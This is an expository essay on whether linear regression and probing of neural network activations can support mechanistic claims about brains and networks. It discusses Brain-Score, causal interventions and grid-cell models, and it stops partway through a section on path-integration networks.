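# Does predicting activations with a linear fit show how a network works? Neural regression, probes and causal tests

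## What a linear fit measures and what a mechanistic claim says

Neural regression and linear probing both fit a linear model to predict something from the activations of an artificial neural network. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The results for a given input are the network's activations. In neural regression, a neuroscientist uses them to predict recordings from a brain. In probing, an AI researcher uses them to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The statistics are nearly the same in both cases. It is easy to read too much into a good prediction, which does not by itself show that the brain works the way the network does or that the network uses the property.

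### The two procedures

An experimenter might show a monkey a thousand pictures while electrodes record from neurons in its visual cortex. The experimenter then runs the same pictures through a network trained to label photographs, reads out the activations of one layer, and fits weights so that a weighted sum of those activations matches the responses of one neuron. Neuroscientists call the result an encoding model. The philosophers Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, describe the weighted sum as a "synthetic neuron" assembled from network units. The experimenter compares it with the real neuron on pictures left out of the fit.

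To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher feeds several thousand sentences to a language model, labels each sentence's subject singular or plural, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of activations is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes encoding models, which predict the brain state from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from the brain state. A probe is a decoding model applied to an AI model, since it predicts the label from the activations.

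Write X for the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, y for the responses or property values, and w for the weights. With the means subtracted, ridge regression picks the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ that the researcher chooses, usually by trying several values on held-out data. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares (OLS). The penalty matters because a layer often has more units than the experiment has inputs. OLS can then usually fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, many of which fail on new inputs. Ridge shrinks the weights, most strongly along directions in which the activations barely vary, where OLS can assign large weights.

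Two scores are common on the held-out inputs. With ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the mean response,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

so that 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time, and negative values are possible. The correlation r between y and ŷ ignores scale and offset. If every predicted swing around the mean is exactly twice too large, r is 1 and R² is 0. A "fit of 0.7" therefore means little until one knows which score it is.

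In brain recordings, a neuron's response to the same picture varies from trial to trial. Suppose the picture accounts for a variance S in the response and trial-to-trial noise for a variance N. If the experimenter averages k repeats of each picture, the highest expected R² for any model of the picture's effect is S / (S + N/k), called the noise ceiling. When S equals N, the ceiling is 0.5 for single trials and 0.8 for averages of four, so a model that scores 0.4 on those averages captures half of the predictable variance. Laboratories estimate the ceiling from the agreement between two halves of the repeats, and they often report scores as a fraction of it. Even a model that reaches the ceiling only predicts the reliable part of that neuron's responses to those pictures, and a very different model might predict it equally well.

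Probe labels usually contain little noise, so the difficulty in interpreting a probe's accuracy is deciding what baseline to compare it with. If 70 percent of the sentences have singular subjects, a probe with 70 percent accuracy may have learned nothing, because answering "singular" every time would give the same score.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who report a good fit may have any of several claims in mind. With subject number in a language model as the example, they are:

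1. The property can be predicted. On new sentences, some fitted function of the activations gives the subject's number better than chance.
2. The property is linearly available to the next layer. One weighted sum is enough to recover it, so a unit further on could pick it up if it had the right incoming weights.
3. The network uses the property. Changing this information inside the network changes the output in the way its supposed role predicts, for instance from "is" to "are".
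4. Named parts and operations produce the behaviour. These units locate the subject, those register its number, and a further set carries the number to the verb.

Information that is available to the next layer should be distinguished from information that is merely predictable from the activations, because of how units work. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives the standard simplification of a neuron's output as N[Σ aⱼnⱼ + b], a weighted sum of the inputs nⱼ plus a constant b, passed through a simple nonlinearity N. A linear probe has the same form as the expression in brackets. A large nonlinear probe may do much of the computing itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the information is available to the next layer.

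A successful linear probe shows only that later stages could use the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) list as a benefit of decoding that it reveals information downstream neurons might use, and as a limit that decoders are generally not models of how the brain processes information. In brain imaging, even the claim that the information is available is weaker, because a voxel (one small cube of a brain scan) pools the activity of a great many neurons and no cell takes voxels as its input. A network may also use information that only a nonlinear function can recover, so a failed linear probe does not show that the property plays no part in the network's computation.

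A claim about mechanism also needs to specify a level of description. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. Its function is to add. Its algorithm might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and its implementation might use cogs or silicon. Two registers that always give the same totals can differ in both algorithm and implementation, and even two that share an algorithm can have different hardware. The claim that the brain and the network share a mechanism is usually about the algorithm, and it should specify which algorithm they share.

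### Why the weights do not name the parts

One might hope to get from prediction to parts by looking at the fitted weights: if a channel has a large weight, surely the information is there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with two recording channels why this fails. The first channel picks up a signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

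x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best decoder has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's because subtracting it cancels the noise.

In the next example, two classes have different averages on the first channel and the same average on the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best linear combination correlates at 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

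Haufe and colleagues address this problem for linear decoders by distinguishing the filter, the weights that extract the signal, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a single decoded signal, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, that output is s. If the signal and heartbeat are independent, s covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. The same caution applies to the weights of an encoding model built on network activations, although neuroscientists seldom call such a model a decoder. The units of a layer are correlated, and a unit may receive its weight because it cancels something that other units carry.

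We can know where a signal appears without knowing what it does. Weichwald and colleagues illustrate this with small causal diagrams. If one brain feature, X₁, causes both a response and a second feature, X₂, then X₂ predicts the response without influencing it. If X₂ instead affects the response only through X₁, a decoder that already has X₁ gains nothing from X₂ and may discard it, even though X₂ is a cause. By their analysis, only models that predict brain features from a randomised stimulus identify causal effects without further assumptions. These models identify the stimulus's effects on brain features, but not which of those effects matter for behaviour.

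### The inference from fit to mechanism

Many researchers argue, openly or not, that a network shares the brain's mechanism because it predicts the brain's responses well. They reason that a network with the same mechanism would predict those responses well, and this one does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, collect phrases of this sort from the literature and put them into logical form. If Q is "the model does what people do" and P is "the model correlates with human data", the argument infers Q from "if Q then P" and P. This is invalid, a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Anyone who inferred the inside of one clock from the inside of the other would be wrong.

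Reversing the first premise, to "if P then Q", would make the argument valid. Guest and Martin think that much of the literature reads as if researchers had done this, but that hardly anyone believes the reversed premise when it is spelled out. It would imply that a model which fails to do what people do cannot correlate with human data. Yet image networks that correlate well with human data also make errors no person would make, such as labelling a panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels too slight for people to notice. When that happens, researchers adjust the network rather than conclude that the correlation was never there.

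This is right as a point of logic, but it doesn't settle much about evidence, because any successful prediction that supports a scientific theory has the same invalid form. Guest and Martin acknowledge that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has this form too. I think their more serious objection is that abduction needs a selection of good explanations to choose from, which the field may not have yet.

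How much a good fit should move us then depends on how well the rivals would have predicted. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a shared mechanism against its rivals change by the ratio

P(good fit | shared mechanism) / P(good fit | rivals)

Suppose a shared mechanism is as likely as not, and would give a good fit with probability 0.9. If rival explanations would give a good fit with probability 0.1, seeing one raises the chance of a shared mechanism from 50 to 90 percent. If they would do so with probability 0.8, the chance rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

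A regression between a network's activations and a monkey's neural activity can succeed even if the two process pictures differently. Nothing in the network acts on the monkey. The same picture drives both, so the regression can succeed whenever both respond to the same things about it. A flexible mapping makes success easier. With probes, the main concern is that the network may contain the information, or something correlated with it, without using it.

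The first premise, that a shared mechanism predicts well, also holds only if the recordings are clean enough, the stimuli are varied enough and the mapping class includes the right transformation. A poor fit may mean that one of these conditions is not met.

### What philosophers require of a mechanistic model

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Stuart Glennan's minimal definition, on which a mechanism is a set of parts that together produce a phenomenon through what each part does, how the parts affect one another and how they are organised. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this way of thinking into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. The test requires that the model's variables correspond to components, activities and organisational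 features of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. A model that fails the test may describe the phenomenon accurately, but it does not explain it.

A regression score can support at most the first half of a mechanistic claim. It may show that some combination of network units rises and falls with a neuron's activity. It does not test whether the units influence one another as the neurons do, and the regression weights are not connections in the network or the brain.

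Not everyone accepts that neuroscience explains only by mechanisms. Ross reports in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* that some people think certain mathematical models explain without reference to the underlying mechanisms. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues call the question in their title ill-posed. They want researchers to state first what they mean by explanation and which features of the network they attribute to the brain. Someone might attribute the order of processing stages but not the learning rule, and nobody attributes the number of units. That seems sensible, and it leaves 3M as a fair standard for anyone who uses the word "mechanism". Interpretability has adopted a similar standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by explanations that are, among other things,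 causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

Cao and Yamins propose a looser version of 3M, which they call 3M++. The model must be "runnable", meaning detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon when run. Its mapping to the brain must follow the principles that neuroscientists already use to map one animal's brain onto another's. The neurons of two monkeys do not correspond one to one, so comparing the animals requires transforming one set of responses into the other, and 3M++ allows the same kind of transformation between model and brain. They conclude that, by these criteria, some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual system at an abstract level.

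This gives a principled way to decide how flexible a fit may be, which ridge regression alone does not. I doubt that it is strict enough. Two monkeys share a visual mechanism by descent, so a loose mapping between them does little harm. A network isn't guaranteed to share that mechanism, so an equally loose mapping may fit well even when the network works differently.

Grujičić also argues, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, that measures of similarity leave the mechanism underdetermined. She criticises representational similarity analysis, which does not use regression. It records how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are, once in the brain and once in the model, and compares the two tables of differences. The result depends on how difference is measured. Correlation compares the shapes of two response patterns and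 ignores their overall strength, while Euclidean distance takes strength into account. In one brain-imaging study that she discusses, people saw faces turned to five angles. With correlation, the data from a face-selective region favoured the hypothesis that neurons are tuned to a single view. With Euclidean distance, the data could not distinguish that hypothesis from one in which neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. Researchers rarely justify choosing one measure over the other by arguing that it tracks what the brain uses to recognise objects.

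The argument needs some change to apply to regression, which involves no choice between those two distances. Grujičić and Illari connect it to regression through the synthetic neuron. The fitting procedure does not ensure that the activations that go into the synthetic neuron are the ones that matter when the network recognises an object, so the comparison may rest on features irrelevant to the task. Grujičić proposes intervening on neural populations, which she calls the gold standard. Where that is not possible, she would check whether systems that score as internally similar also make similar mistakes.

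### Three kinds of intervention

In an intervention, researchers change activations during a run and then measure the output. Correlations can still be evidence for a mechanism. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) distinguishes mechanistic explanations, which must be causal, from the evidence for them, which may be correlational or come from lesions and stimulation. But a claim that a network uses some information is a claim about what would happen if that information were different, and the direct way to test it is to change the information.

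Suppose a probe has found a direction in a language model's activations that separates singular from plural subjects. In an ablation, the researcher removes that direction while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" remains more likely than "is". In steering, the researcher adds the plural direction while the model processes "The key to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" becomes more likely. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on both phrases and replaces the singular run's value along the direction with the value from the plural run. If the direction carries the grammatical number that the model uses to choose the verb, the verb should change and the rest of the model's behaviour should stay the same.

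In the heartbeat example, the effect of an intervention depends on which channels it changes. Suppose a small network's output unit computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and s is the signal. Ablating x₂ by setting it to zero changes the output from s to s + d, which is wrong, so the output depends on a channel that carries no information about the signal. Steering by adding 2 to x₁ alone raises the output by 2. Adding 2 to both channels leaves the output unchanged, though a probe that reads only x₁ would register a stronger signal.

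For an interchange, take one input with s = 1 and d = 5, whose channels are (6, 5), and another with s = 3 and d = 2, whose channels are (5, 2). Copying only the first channel's value from the second run into the first gives (5, 5) and an output of 0, which matches neither input's signal. Copying the component along the direction (1, −1) instead gives (7, 4) and an output of 3, the second input's signal. In this network, the output depends on a signal that lies along a direction across both channels, so swapping one channel at a time would miss it.

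Neuroscientists can seldom edit a brain this precisely, but they can edit the network. In a 2022 study, Sexton and Love used a linear map to translate brain recordings into activations for a network layer, replaced the layer's own activations with them, and checked whether the network could still categorise pictures. Earlier comparisons had matched early layers to early visual areas and late layers to late ones. Colaço and colleagues report that even recordings from earlier visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when inserted into a high layer, which counts against attributing the network's sequence of layers to the visual system.

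## Visual cortex: different architectures with nearly the same score

Vision researchers came to rank networks publicly by how well they predict neural activity, treating a better fit as evidence of a more similar mechanism. The neural data come from macaque monkeys, whose visual system processes a picture in a series of brain areas called the ventral stream: V1, V2, V4 and finally the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. V1 neurons respond mainly to edges. A linear classifier can identify the object in a picture from the activity of many IT neurons, even when the object's position, size and pose vary widely.

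### From a regression to a ranking

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at pictures of objects pasted onto unrelated natural scenes. The objects came from eight categories, such as faces, boats and chairs. They then measured how well convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, predicted each IT site. They drew 2,016 networks at random, tuned 2,043 to categorise the objects and tuned 1,876 to predict IT. Networks that categorised well also tended to predict IT well, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those tuned to categorise. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as the networks tuned to predict it.

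Following this trend, Yamins and colleagues built a larger network that matched human performance on the task. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models, and the layer below predicted 51.7 percent in V4. The team used neural data only to fit the final regression weights. As a control, they tested a hypothetical observer with access only to each object's category. It predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did, so the network captured information beyond category.

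Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, turned this kind of regression into a standard benchmark. The neural part of the original version works as follows:

1. Two macaques see 2,560 grayscale pictures of pasted objects, each for 100 milliseconds and about 50 times over. For 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, the experimenters average the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears.
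2. A network processes the same pictures. The researchers read out several layers and compress each to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most.
3. For each recorded site, they fit weights on some of the pictures. They use partial least squares, a linear method that, like ridge regression, limits the flexibility of the fit. It does so by first finding a few combinations of features, here 25, that vary with the response.
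4. They correlate predicted and recorded responses on the held-out pictures, take the median over the sites in an area, and average over several splits of the pictures.
5. They repeat this for every layer they read out and usually keep the best layer's score for each area.

The third score comes from a behavioural test in which people saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it contained. The score measures how closely the pictures that are hard for the network match those that were hard for people. The overall Brain-Score is the unweighted mean of the V4, IT and behavioural scores.

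Schrimpf and colleagues justify the ranking by saying that the networks most functionally similar to the brain "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". This is close to the reversed premise that, according to Guest and Martin, hardly anyone believes once it is spelled out.

### How little the scores separate

These are the 2018 scores for seven of the 25 entries, with each network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

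| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| CORnet-S | 74.7 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.338 | 0.525 |
| Best BaseNet | 47.6 | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| AlexNet | 57.7 | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
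| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 57.5 | 0.641 | 0.542 | 0.180 | 0.454 |

PNASNet and the best BaseNet, a small network built in the researchers' own laboratory, differ by 35 percentage points in accuracy but only 0.002 in IT score. All 25 IT scores lie between 0.542 and 0.606. Behaviour scores range more than three times as widely and determine much of the overall ranking. They account for nearly three quarters of the 0.061 gap in overall score between DenseNet-169 and AlexNet.

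The scores had also hardly risen since 2014. The 2014 network explained 48.5 percent of the reliable variance in IT and 51.7 percent in V4. The best later correlations correspond to roughly 45 and 51 percent, after squaring them and dividing by the noise ceilings (0.817 for IT and 0.892 for V4). The comparison is loose because the pictures and the regression method changed.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a range of networks through the Brain-Score procedure, including some with convolution, some with attention, in which each patch of an image draws on the others, and some with connections that skip layers. The standard deviation of the scores across architectures was 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a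 similar result for human data: all the architectures tested did equally well once trained and fitted. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) makes controlled comparisons among 224 models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among studies in which training data and training objective often matter more than architecture, with other factors controlled.

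A gap of 0.005 may be reproducible, but it is weak evidence about mechanism, because choices unrelated to the brain, such as which layers to read out, could plausibly change a score by as much. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues call CORnet-S, then at the top of Brain-Score, the best current model of the ventral stream. CORnet-S is recurrent, which means it feeds activity back through the same units. The team compared variants of the circuit and found that recurrence was the main predictor of the score, which is better evidence for their claim than rank alone. But DenseNet-169, which has no recurrence, had scored slightly higher than CORnet-S in 2018.

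### Why V1 is the exception

In V1, Han and colleagues found that one family of models, VOneNet, clearly scored best and took the top three places. Its designers built in properties that physiologists had already measured in V1 neurons. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) reports a similar pattern. On its V1 data, handcrafted filters tuned to the orientation and spacing of edges predict neurons' responses substantially better than learned networks do. Training AlexNet to label photographs improves its V1 score only modestly over the same network with random weights.

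This is probably because researchers know roughly which filters V1 neurons apply, and learning to label photographs doesn't reproduce those filters closely enough. Linear predictivity can therefore separate models when one of them contains a specific, correct hypothesis about what the neurons compute. Nobody has an equally specific hypothesis about IT to build into a model. The V1 result gives the method some support, though experiments on V1 neurons had already provided evidence for the filters before the regression confirmed it.

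### Why the scores might be so close

The networks may score alike because the regression draws on something they have all learned. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions most aligned with human brain scans were the ones that recurred across networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues found much the same with 162 vision models. Models with more of the shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better, and differences in architecture, objective, training data and size did not explain which dimensions were shared.

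This supports the claim that networks and brains represent some of the same things about pictures. But the score is a poor way to tell whether the brain uses convolution, attention or recurrence, because the part of each network that predicts brain responses doesn't depend on that choice. Architecture may matter more before training. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss evidence that the structure of an untrained convolutional network already helps explain its alignment with the brain.

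*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues) reports that language models, trained only on text, accurately predict visual responses in people and monkeys. Monkeys do not read, so these predictions probably don't depend on a language mechanism that the models and monkeys share. A good fit is weaker evidence that a model works like the visual cortex if models that work differently can also fit well.

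### Objects or backgrounds?

Brain-Score is meant to measure how well a network models object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested whether it does, using the benchmark's own pictures. The data set includes objects in a standard pose on several backgrounds. They fitted the regression on all the pictures in other poses and half of those in the standard pose, and kept 168 pairs of pictures for the test. In the control condition, they gave the network the same picture the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, they gave it a picture of the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background. The swap cut the explained variance by more than half for the four networks they tried, although it should have made little difference if the score depended only on the object.

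So a large part of the IT score comes from things other than the object. In the 2014 control, the network did better than the all-knowing categoriser. Yamins and colleagues attributed this to the hierarchical structure the network shares with the ventral stream, but some of the advantage may come from the network's access to the background.

The experiment does not show that networks and IT treat backgrounds differently. If the monkey's neurons had ignored the background, a regression fitted on many backgrounds should have learned to ignore it too, and the swap would have lowered the score only slightly. The neurons probably responded to the background, in which case even a perfect copy of the monkey's IT would have mispredicted their responses when shown the wrong one. Running a second monkey's recordings through the same swap would show how much the score drops for a system that shares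 the mechanism. Malhotra and Bowers also suspect that texture accounts for part of the score that survived the swap, because many networks recognise objects by texture where people use shape. Their four networks do not test this. A test would need pictures that vary texture and shape independently.

### What one number hides

Two networks can earn the same score by making different errors. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, show how by breaking the error of ridge regression into parts. They first split a network's activations into principal components. Write μᵢ for the strength of component i, and Wᵢ for the share of the neurons' response that lies along it. After training on p pictures, the error that remains on component i is WᵢEᵢ, where

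Eᵢ is proportional to 1 / (pμᵢ + κ)²

and κ is a constant that depends on the ridge penalty and on the strengths of all the components. The total error is the sum of the WᵢEᵢ. Since p multiplies μᵢ, the regression learns the strong components from few pictures and the weak ones only from many. A network therefore predicts well if the neurons' responses fall mostly along its strong components. It can get there through the strengths μᵢ, through the alignment Wᵢ, or through both.

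Two numbers summarise how the error is spread over components. With eᵢ = WᵢEᵢ, the radius R is √(Σeᵢ²), the dimension D is (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ², and the total error is R√D. Two networks can have the same total error of 0.4 with different values of R and D. If one has an error of 0.4 on a single component and none elsewhere, R is 0.4 and D is 1. If the other has an error of 0.1 on each of four components and none elsewhere, R is 0.2 and D is 4.

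This analysis covered 516 stages of 32 networks. The theory predicted the measured errors closely, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Stages with similar errors varied in radius and dimension. In V2, V4 and IT, training shrank the radius and raised the dimension, so the remaining error was smaller but more spread out. This improvement came from better alignment with the neural responses. In V1, training made little difference to the error. The analysis explains how a network gets its score, but it doesn't show whether two networks with the same radius and dimension fail on the same pictures, because each network has its own components.

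Yerxa and colleagues split the score in two further ways, the first by type of picture. Their V1 and V2 data include synthetic textures, such as bark, and noise images with the same spectral energy but none of the texture's higher-order structure. The models predicted V2 neurons significantly better for the textures than for the noise, with no such difference for V1 neurons. For V4, the pictures ranged from intact photographs to versions scrambled into texture within larger and larger windows, and the predictions became much worse once the windows exceeded 1.6 degrees of visual angle. The candidate models generally shared these patterns, so splitting by picture type reveals common weaknesses that cannot be seen in a single score but does little to distinguish one model from another.

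Limiting the number of network units has a larger effect. For each neuron, Yerxa and colleagues selected between 5 and 1,000 units with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then refitted the weights of those units with ridge regression. Trained networks generally stood out more clearly from random ones when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the random network narrowed the gap to a trained one only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. In V2, the models differed mainly in how well their few best units predicted the neurons, and each gained about the same from additional units. Part of a normal score therefore reflects the regression's freedom to combine many units.

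### The reply: map models as one would map animals

A flexible regression may pass too many models, but requiring single network units to match single neurons is too strict, because even another monkey would fail that test. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Cao and Yamins, turns those two researchers' looser standard into a working method. It defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. A model should then map onto a brain, and the brain onto the model, using only those functions.

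A good candidate for the class must meet two demands. It must predict one subject's responses in an area from another subject's responses in the same area. It must also keep different areas apart, which the team calls specificity. They measure specificity with a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between one set of responses and those from the same area in other subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, s is 0.75. A mapping that is too strict makes a large, because even the same area looks different in two subjects. One that is too loose makes b small, because everything resembles everything else.

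The team tested candidates on artificial networks, where they could measure every unit. They trained copies of one network from different random starting points and treated each copy as an animal. Ridge regression predicted the middle layers of one copy from another only moderately well because of the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a unit's summed input into its output. The relation between copies was almost linear before that step, stopped being so after it, and became almost linear again at the next layer's summed inputs. The team calls this pattern zippering.

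A small example shows why. The networks used the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), where z is a unit's summed input. Suppose that whenever a unit in the first copy receives z, a unit in the second receives −z, a perfect linear relation. When z is −5, −1, 1 and 5, the first unit's outputs are about 0.01, 0.31, 1.31 and 5.01, and the second unit's are the same numbers in reverse order. Plotted against each other, these outputs form a sharply bent curve that no straight line fits. The remedy is to undo the softplus in the first copy, fit the linear map there, and apply the softplus again to predict the second copy's outputs.

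This zippering transform predicted substantially better than ridge regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns to do the same mapping was not much more accurate, so the transform was probably close to the best achievable. It also had higher specificity than ridge regression and than soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual units. Soft matching did badly on both prediction and specificity because it failed to match the same layer across two copies of a network, which shows that a stricter test is not necessarily more discriminating. Thobani and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off between prediction and specificity.

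Data from real brains gave partial support. In recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli, an approximate version of the transform predicted the same area in a held-out mouse better than ridge regression did. In human brain scans, it did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because each voxel blurs the effect of the activation function over many neurons. Ridge regression was the best candidate there for both prediction and specificity.

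Mapping in both directions made a larger difference to the ranking of models. The usual score measures only how well a network predicts the brain, so a network with every feature the brain has and a thousand others would score perfectly. Predicting the network from the brain penalises the extra features, because the brain's responses can't predict them. On the human data, a topographic network, trained under an additional spatial constraint, scored nearly the same as networks without that constraint when the models were used to predict the brain. It scored much higher than they did when the brain was used to predict the models, which agrees with earlier evidence in its favour.

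This answers the objection that linear mappings are an arbitrary choice, and the two-way test is an improvement that other laboratories could adopt immediately. It does less to address the concern about mechanism. Specificity here means telling one layer or brain area from another among subjects that share a mechanism. A method that can do this may still fail to tell a convolutional network from a transformer that has learned the same features. With the mouse data, once the team averaged the two directions, all the mapping methods separated the candidate models about equally well, including the methods with poor specificity. The human result also uses ridge regression, which critics had found too permissive, so the gain there comes from testing the second direction.

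When recordings fail to predict a network feature, the feature may still be present in neurons that nobody recorded, because electrodes sample a small fraction of an area's neurons. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also question whether networks with different random starting points vary in anything like the way animals do. The activation function is still an encouraging case, because a detail of how units work changed which mapping was right. Finding that animals require the same correction teaches us something about neurons that a plain regression score would miss.

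### The defence of broad benchmarks

Schrimpf and colleagues could fairly object that nobody meant the IT regression to be the only evidence. They built Brain-Score as a composite so that laboratories could keep adding tests, and they warned that it shows which of two models is better but not why. The behavioural test was useful from the start because it separated networks that the IT score could not. A model that passes many tests, each of which rules out different rivals, deserves more confidence than one that does very well on a single test.

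How much more a combined benchmark shows than a single test depends on how different its tests are and how it combines them. Averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one. VGG-19, for example, had the best V4 score of the 25 networks and one of the worst for IT. The pictures in the behavioural test were also made much like those the monkeys saw, with objects pasted onto backgrounds, so a confound in one test may recur in the next. More regressions on similar pictures would not remove it. The additions planned in 2018 were more varied. They included distorted and artistic images, the timing of responses, and anatomy, such as the number of layers and how they connect, which a regression on responses leaves almost unconstrained. They also included causal manipulations, which Schrimpf and colleagues thought might constrain models more strongly.

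## Grid cells and reading: high scores with other explanations

The vision networks explained only about half of the reliable variance in IT, and none did much better than the rest. In two other fields, researchers reported a network that predicted nearly all of the reliable variance, in one case in recordings from mice moving about an arena and in the other in recordings from people reading short passages. In both cases, critics found explanations for the high score that don't require the network and the brain to share a mechanism.

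### Networks that track position

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at one of many regularly spaced places. These places form a triangular lattice across the floor, and neuroscientists call the pattern hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells fire at only one or a few places. Grid cells form groups called modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. An animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

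Most theories of grid cells connect them to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. To model this, researchers train a recurrent network to output a simulated animal's position, given its velocity at each step. The output units usually imitate place cells, each of which is active near a particular location. After training, the researchers compute each hidden unit's rate map, which is its average activity at every location, and compare these maps with those of real cells.

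In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021), Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues used neural networks to predict the activity of 620 cells from 12 foraging mice. Most entorhinal cells are not grid cells and have irregular firing maps, and the team wanted a model that covered these too. They divided the floor into bins, fitted each cell's activity as a regularised linear function of the network's units on a random 20 percent of the bins, and tested the fit on the rest. They chose this method because it predicted one mouse's cells well from another's. Ridge regression between mice gave a median score above 0.8, while pairing each cell with its single best counterpart gave about 0.5.

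The best network had place-cell outputs, gates that control how it updates its memory, and hidden units whose activations cannot be negative. It reached nearly 100 percent of the noise ceiling. A model built to produce only grid cells predicted the whole population poorly.

Nayebi and colleagues had evidence beyond this score. When they trained the best network in a larger arena than the mice's, it still explained 90 percent of the variance. They also compared grid scores, which measure how closely a rate map resembles a hexagonal lattice. This comparison involves no fitting, and only the best network's distribution of scores was statistically indistinguishable from the mice's. However, for most architectures an untrained network matched the mice's distribution better than a trained one, so the best network's match is weak evidence that the task shaped the cells.

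### How much the grids depend on the output

Several papers had presented grid-like units as a natural result of learning to path integrate. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training settings and output codes. They concentrated on settings near those that had produced grids before. They counted a network as a possible success if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had a grid-like unit.

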